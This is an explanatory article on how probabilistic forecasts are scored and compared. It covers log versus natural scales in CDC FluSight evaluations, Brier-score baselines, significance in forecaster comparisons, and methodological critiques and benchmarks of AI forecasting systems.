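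A second forecast, with averages of 2 and 8, leads to the same divisions and gets the same allocation scores. Its CRPS, summed over the two places, is 3.0, compared with 4.9 for the first forecast. That difference is irrelevant to an authority sharing out a fixed stock, but it could matter a great deal to one deciding how many ventilators to buy.

The allocation score is proper because a forecaster who reports her true beliefs gets the division of resources she expects to work best. It treats a unit of unmet need as equally bad everywhere, which fits Bracher and colleagues' concern for absolute numbers, but it rewards forecasters for getting the relative needs of different places right. Gerding and colleagues applied it to US hospital admission forecasts from before and during the Omicron wave that peaked in January 2022, and found that its ranking of models could differ substantially from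 the WIS ranking. The allocations were hypothetical, and the method does not cover resources, such as vaccines, that change how many people fall ill.

In his thesis, Bosse cites this work as an interesting example of scoring designed for epidemiology and calls custom scores based on specific decisions a promising approach. Such scores suit an agency that knows which decision it faces. A Forecast Hub has many users with different decisions to make, so it needs general-purpose scores and must choose a scale for them.

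### What official evaluations now report

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used to report log-scale scores as an additional result in its FluSight challenge, but now uses the log scale for the main score. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024), which Bosse co-authored, reported both scales for forecasts of weekly hospital admissions. The same five models led on both scales in each season, although their order changed slightly in 2022–23. The scale could matter much more for lower-ranked models. In 2022–23, a model from Johns Hopkins University had a WIS 1.88 times that of the baseline on the natural scale, the worst of 18 entries. On the log scale its ratio was 0.82, which put it sixth. A model that badly overshoots in populous states would show this pattern.

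For the following season, CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* used relative WIS on log-transformed counts as its primary score, citing the 2023 paper. CDC said this was to minimise the effect of differences in count size between jurisdictions. It also excluded national forecasts because national admissions are much larger than any state's. On this score, the FluSight ensemble beat 27 of the 28 models. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) used the same score for hospital admission forecasts from 2021/22 to 2024/25.

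CDC describes relative WIS as a ratio of geometric means of the WIS. If CDC takes these means over individual forecasts, it is in effect averaging the logarithms of the scores, which can reward overconfidence even when the counts were properly transformed beforehand. For the European Hub, Bosse and colleagues used a pairwise method that takes the geometric mean only after ordinary averaging.

Evaluations of forecasts for England have used different transformations. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* reports the WIS for COVID-19 projections on the natural and log scales, and interprets the log-scale score as an approximate relative error. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* divides admissions by population before computing the WIS, so that regional and national scores are comparable.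 This removes the effect of population size, but weeks with high admission rates still count more than weeks with low rates.

For the European COVID-19 Hub, *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (2026) uses pairwise comparisons to address a related problem. The WIS tends to be lower when incidence is low, so ensembles available mainly in quiet periods would otherwise have looked better. Comparing ensembles only on shared dates removes that advantage, but does not by itself change how much each shared date counts.

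The R package *scoringutils*, which Bosse maintains, has made it easier to score forecasts on several scales. It computes proper scores for several kinds of forecast and compares models that have missing forecasts. Its manual (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) lists transforming data before scoring among the package's main functions. The CDC used the package for its 2023–24 evaluation. According to Bosse's thesis, it has also supported work for Médecins Sans Frontières and for the public health agencies of the UK and the European Union.

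The term "log scale" can still be misleading. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics* (2026), on forecasting West Nile virus, says that it follows FluSight's log-scale convention, but its formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of the model's WIS to the baseline's. When that ratio compares two average scores, taking its logarithm doesn't change the ranking of models, and large counts still dominate the averages.

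## How does Bosse think scores should be chosen and read when forecasters are compared?

After choosing a scale, an evaluator still has to choose a score, decide what counts as a good value, and judge whether one forecaster's lead is more than luck. Bosse addresses all three problems in his thesis. He had already written about the last two in posts while at Metaculus.

### Choosing a score for the people who use the forecast

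The two match forecasts described earlier had equal log scores but very different CRPS values. Which score is appropriate depends on what the forecast is for. The two forecasts are equally good for a bettor who is paid only if she names the exact result, so a local score such as the log score fits. If being far off is worse than being slightly off, the forecast concentrated near the result is better, and a global score such as the CRPS will reflect that.

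The two scores also treat overconfidence differently. In one of his examples, Bosse takes outcomes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 and varies the standard deviation that the forecaster reports. Standard formulas give these expected scores:

| Reported standard deviation | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (overconfident) | 3.84 | 3.05 |
| 5 (correct) | 3.03 | 2.82 |
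| 10 (underconfident) | 3.35 | 3.28 |

Both scores are best when the forecast's spread matches the true spread. The log score penalises halving the spread more than doubling it, while the CRPS does the opposite. The log score also reacts more strongly to large misses. If a forecast is normal with a standard deviation of 1, moving the outcome from 2 to 4 standard deviations from the mean raises the CRPS from 1.5 to 3.4 and the log score from 2.9 to 8.9.

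Neither score measures usefulness directly. A forecast that is too low may harm a hospital more than one that is too high by the same amount. A biased forecast that gets the trend right may help a health authority more than one that is closer to the truth but gets the trend wrong. Bosse concludes that the score should reflect what a forecast's users value, and he sees the composite and decision-based scores discussed earlier as possible ways to do this.

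Having so many options also lets evaluators reach the conclusion they prefer. Bosse warns that results can change a lot with the score, the forecast horizon or the transformation, and that this is easy to miss because numbers seem objective. In his own study of human and model forecasts for Germany and Poland, scores varied so much between weeks, places and horizons that the interpretation could depend on how he and his co-authors evaluated the forecasts. They used only the natural scale there, and in the later UK tournament the choice of scale changed which forecast came first.

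He recommends that researchers show many different scores, agree on reporting standards and consider preregistering their studies. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* similarly argues that platforms should ideally commit in advance to one consistent framework. Showing many scores lets readers see whether a result depends on which score is used, but only committing in advance stops an evaluator from headlining the most flattering one.

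### What counts as a good score?

Bosse argues that a raw score means little without a baseline, because it depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as the skill of the forecaster. He points out that it is much easier to predict whether a stone will fall than whether a stock will rise.

The usual baseline for yes/no questions, a Brier score of 0.25 for always answering 50%, does not solve the problem. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster who knows only how often a kind of event happens, b, can expect a score of b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for coin tosses but 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. They imagine a benchmark with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses averages about 0.125. Another who knows only the base rate of the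 rare events, but improves to 0.15 on the coin tosses, averages about 0.10 and ranks higher. Skill on rare events thus has little effect on the average Brier score.

In a post for the Metaculus Journal, Bosse proposed a baseline that does not require knowing how hard the questions are. Someone who forecasts a probability p presumably believes it. From her own point of view, her expected Brier score is

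p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p).

Bosse calls this the subjective expected score. An evaluator can compute it from the forecasts alone and compare it with the score the forecaster actually received. If the true probability is t, the expected difference between the two is (t − p)(1 − 2p). For an event with a true probability of 80%, this gives:

| Forecast | Expected actual score | Subjective expected score | Difference |
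|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.17 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The forecasts of 70% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, but we can tell them apart by comparing each forecaster's actual score with the score she expects if her own forecast is right (her subjective expected score). The underconfident forecaster does better than she expects, and the overconfident one does worse. In simulations with 1,000 questions at a time, Bosse found that systematic over- or underconfidence mainly changed the subjective expected score, while random noise mainly worsened the actual score.

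But the difference is not a proper score, and forecasters can easily game it. The factor (1 − 2p) is zero at p = 0.5 whatever the truth is. Someone who answers 50% to every question without reading it expects a score of 0.25 and gets 0.25, so they seem to know exactly how accurate they are. Bosse acknowledges this and presents the idea as exploratory. It can help diagnose problems in a set of honest forecasts, but evaluators should not use it to award prizes.

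An impressive score can also be a sign of easy questions. Bosse imagines an oracle that advertises a Brier score of 0.085. Even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities could expect that score only if the questions were fairly predictable, for example if every event had a probability of about 9% or 91%. A mix of near-certain questions and a few open ones could produce the same average.

### Telling skill from luck

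Comparing two forecasters on the same questions removes much of the effect of question difficulty, but chance still affects their scores. Bosse measured the effect of chance with a simulation in *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, published in the Metaculus Journal. He drew 1,000 true probabilities at random between 0 and 1, drew an outcome for each, and repeated this 1,000 times. One forecaster always reported the true probability, and the others reported it with varying amounts of random noise.

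Bosse added the noise to the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because equal steps in probability are not equal changes of opinion. Going from 50% to 55% changes the odds from 1:1 to about 1.2:1, while going from 94.5% to 99.5% changes them from about 17:1 to 199:1. He then computed log scores and used a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference in score per question is distinguishable from zero.

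The perfect forecaster averaged a score of 0.501, and the noisiest, whose noise had a standard deviation of 1, averaged 0.581. With 100 questions, which Bosse considers a lot for a tournament, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. With 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time. A forecaster with half as much noise, whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, won about 24% of the time.

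Judging roughly from these upset rates, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of a significant result would need about 200 questions to distinguish the noisiest forecaster from the perfect one, and about 800 to distinguish the forecaster with half the noise. The number quadruples because halving the noise cuts the average gap in scores to about a quarter but only halves how much that gap varies between questions. Real tournaments need more questions because their outcomes are often related, while Bosse's were independent.

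A commenter asked whether anyone should care about a difference too small to detect after 100 questions. Bosse replied that being consistently off by about 10 percentage points matters, and that standard tests have trouble detecting even that. Another commenter's example supports him. Suppose every event has a 45% chance, and one forecaster always says 45% while another always says 55%. The second forecaster will look better whenever more than half the events occur, which happens 24% of the time with 51 questions and still 8% of the time with 201. Such errors add up for someone who will rely on a forecaster for years, even if a tournament can't reveal them. The first commenter's point is stronger for someone who needs advice on a single question, where the choice between two such forecasters will rarely be decisive.

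Real comparisons are sometimes clearer than the simulation suggests. In *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, Bosse compared the community forecast on Metaculus with prices on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, for 64 questions that appeared on both. The average Brier scores were 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold, and the average log scores were 0.274 and 0.343. The gap in log scores was slightly smaller than the gap between the perfect and the noisiest forecaster in the simulation, but the difference in Brier scores was highly significant (p = 0.0001 in a t-test). Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64 questions, so its advantage did not come from a few lucky forecasts.

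Bosse, who disclosed that he worked for Metaculus, was cautious about this result. Many of the questions concerned the war in Ukraine, so they were probably not independent, and a bot had copied them from Metaculus to Manifold without sampling at random. In his thesis, he cautions more generally, citing the economist Francis Diebold, that showing one set of forecasts was better does not establish that their forecaster is better. During the pandemic, some models performed well for a long time and then failed suddenly when circumstances changed.

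### Claims of superhuman AI forecasting

In 2024, Bosse and three colleagues at FutureSearch criticised four papers claiming that AI systems forecast as well as people or better. They disclosed a conflict of interest, since simple systems that forecast this well would have made much of their work obsolete. Several of their objections concern how the papers used scores.

The first paper, by Schoenegger and colleagues, compared a group of language models with a human crowd on only 31 questions. It treated two forecasters as equivalent if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. A margin for equivalence is useful only if it is smaller than the differences in skill that matter, and this one was too wide. The crowd scored 0.19, so any score up to 0.271 would have counted as equivalent, including the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. Someone who knew every answer in advance would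 also have counted as equivalent to someone who gave each correct answer a probability of 72%.

Halawi and colleagues reported that their system came near the human crowd, with a Brier score of 0.179 against 0.149. Bosse and his co-authors consider this paper by far the best of the four, but point out that Halawi and colleagues elsewhere call a difference of more than 0.02 large. They also object to the paper's use of accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecast was on the right side of 50%. Forecasts of 51% and 99% count the same under this measure, so forecasters have no reason to report their exact beliefs.

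The four critics also object to the human baselines. One paper used Manifold questions that resolved within two weeks, many of which had probably attracted few traders. In another, the AI beat the crowd only after its forecasts were adjusted, and the critics ask whether it would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had been adjusted the same way. They propose calling an AI forecaster superhuman if it consistently beats the crowd on a large, random selection of questions from a high-quality platform. A commenter objected that this is too demanding, because crowds outperform nearly all individuals. The critics answered that a few individuals perform about as well as the crowd, and that matching or beating the crowd was the papers' own claim.

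Their criticisms of method still apply, but their view that no AI forecaster was close to the crowd was about the systems of 2024. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that the company's own system has since scored ahead of the median superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record) on ForecastBench, a public benchmark.

### Larger benchmarks and the return of the scale problem

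One way to deal with small samples is to write more questions. In their 2026 paper, Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch cite his simulation as a reason to do this. They had AI agents draft 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts, filtered them down to 1,499, and had other agents determine the answers. When they redrew the set of questions at random 10,000 times, Gemini 3 Pro came first every time and GPT-5 came second in 99.1% of the draws.

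The paper also gives a baseline for interpreting its Brier scores. About 29% of the events happened, so a forecaster who gave that probability every time would have scored 0.207, compared with Gemini 3 Pro's 0.134. Bosse and his co-authors then split each score into calibration, which measures whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and refinement, which measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5 but scored worse overall (0.155 against 0.149) because its refinement was lower.

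Even with this many questions, some comparisons remained uncertain. On a random subset of 500, giving Gemini 3 Pro extra research on related subquestions improved its score from 0.141 to 0.132. The abstract calls the improvement significant, but it appeared in 94.4% of the random redraws, just short of the 95% needed to meet the conventional 5% threshold even in a one-sided test. The agents also did the extra research two days later, when slightly more information may have been available.

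FutureSearch's newest benchmark, BTF-3 (Bench to the Future 3), asks AI agents to forecast events that have already happened, using only a frozen copy of the web from before the outcome. Over the summer of 2026 it had 1,515 yes/no questions and 392 numeric ones. The current version has 2,015 and 371 (FutureSearch, 2026). FutureSearch scores the yes/no questions with the Brier score and the numeric questions with a ranked probability score, the counterpart of the CRPS for discrete values, and combines the scores into one average.

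Numeric questions can have answers in dollars, percentages or millions of people, so with a raw CRPS the largest numbers would dominate, just as populous countries did in the COVID-19 evaluations. FutureSearch says it normalises the score to lie between 0 and 1, like the Brier score. Its descriptions of the benchmark do not give the formula, and neither does the summary by Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results. FutureSearch says a paper will follow.

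The formula matters because there are several ways to put scores on a range of 0 to 1. For example, an evaluator could average the Brier scores over a list of thresholds. Spacing the thresholds evenly in raw units would resemble scoring on the natural scale, while spacing them by equal ratios would resemble scoring on the log scale. Either method would be proper if the evaluator fixed the thresholds in advance, but the two could favour different forecasters.

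The weights matter too. FutureSearch counts each numeric question three times, on the grounds that a numeric forecast contains more information. Two of the systems on its leaderboard show the effect:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 0.139 | 0.136 |
| Numeric questions | 0.134 | 0.150 |
| Average, numeric questions counted once | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Average, numeric questions counted three times | 0.137 | 0.141 |

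Muse Spark leads GPT-5.6 Sol on yes/no questions, is level with it when every question counts equally, and trails it under FutureSearch's weights, though that last difference is not statistically significant. FutureSearch also publishes the separate scores, so readers can see how much the weighting affects the result.

FutureSearch judges such differences by comparing systems question by question, as Bosse did in his simulation. In the summer version, FutureSearch's own system led the best single model in the comparison by 0.010 on 1,810 shared questions, give or take about 0.003. Halving that uncertainty would take four times as many questions, so FutureSearch gives little weight to comparisons based on a few dozen.

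Adding more questions does not make the Brier score more sensitive to errors at small probabilities. FutureSearch notes that the score hardly distinguishes a forecast of 3% from one of 0.3%, although the odds differ tenfold. If the true probability is 0.3%, forecasting 3% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0007. Forecasting 60% for a fair coin toss worsens it by 0.01, about 14 times as much. Each error worsens the expected log score by about 0.02. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration together. Bosse similarly advises showing several scores.

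Metaculus ranks AI models with head-to-head peer scores, which are essentially differences between forecasters' log scores on the same question. These differences are the same on any scale, so Metaculus avoids the normalisation problem in BTF-3.
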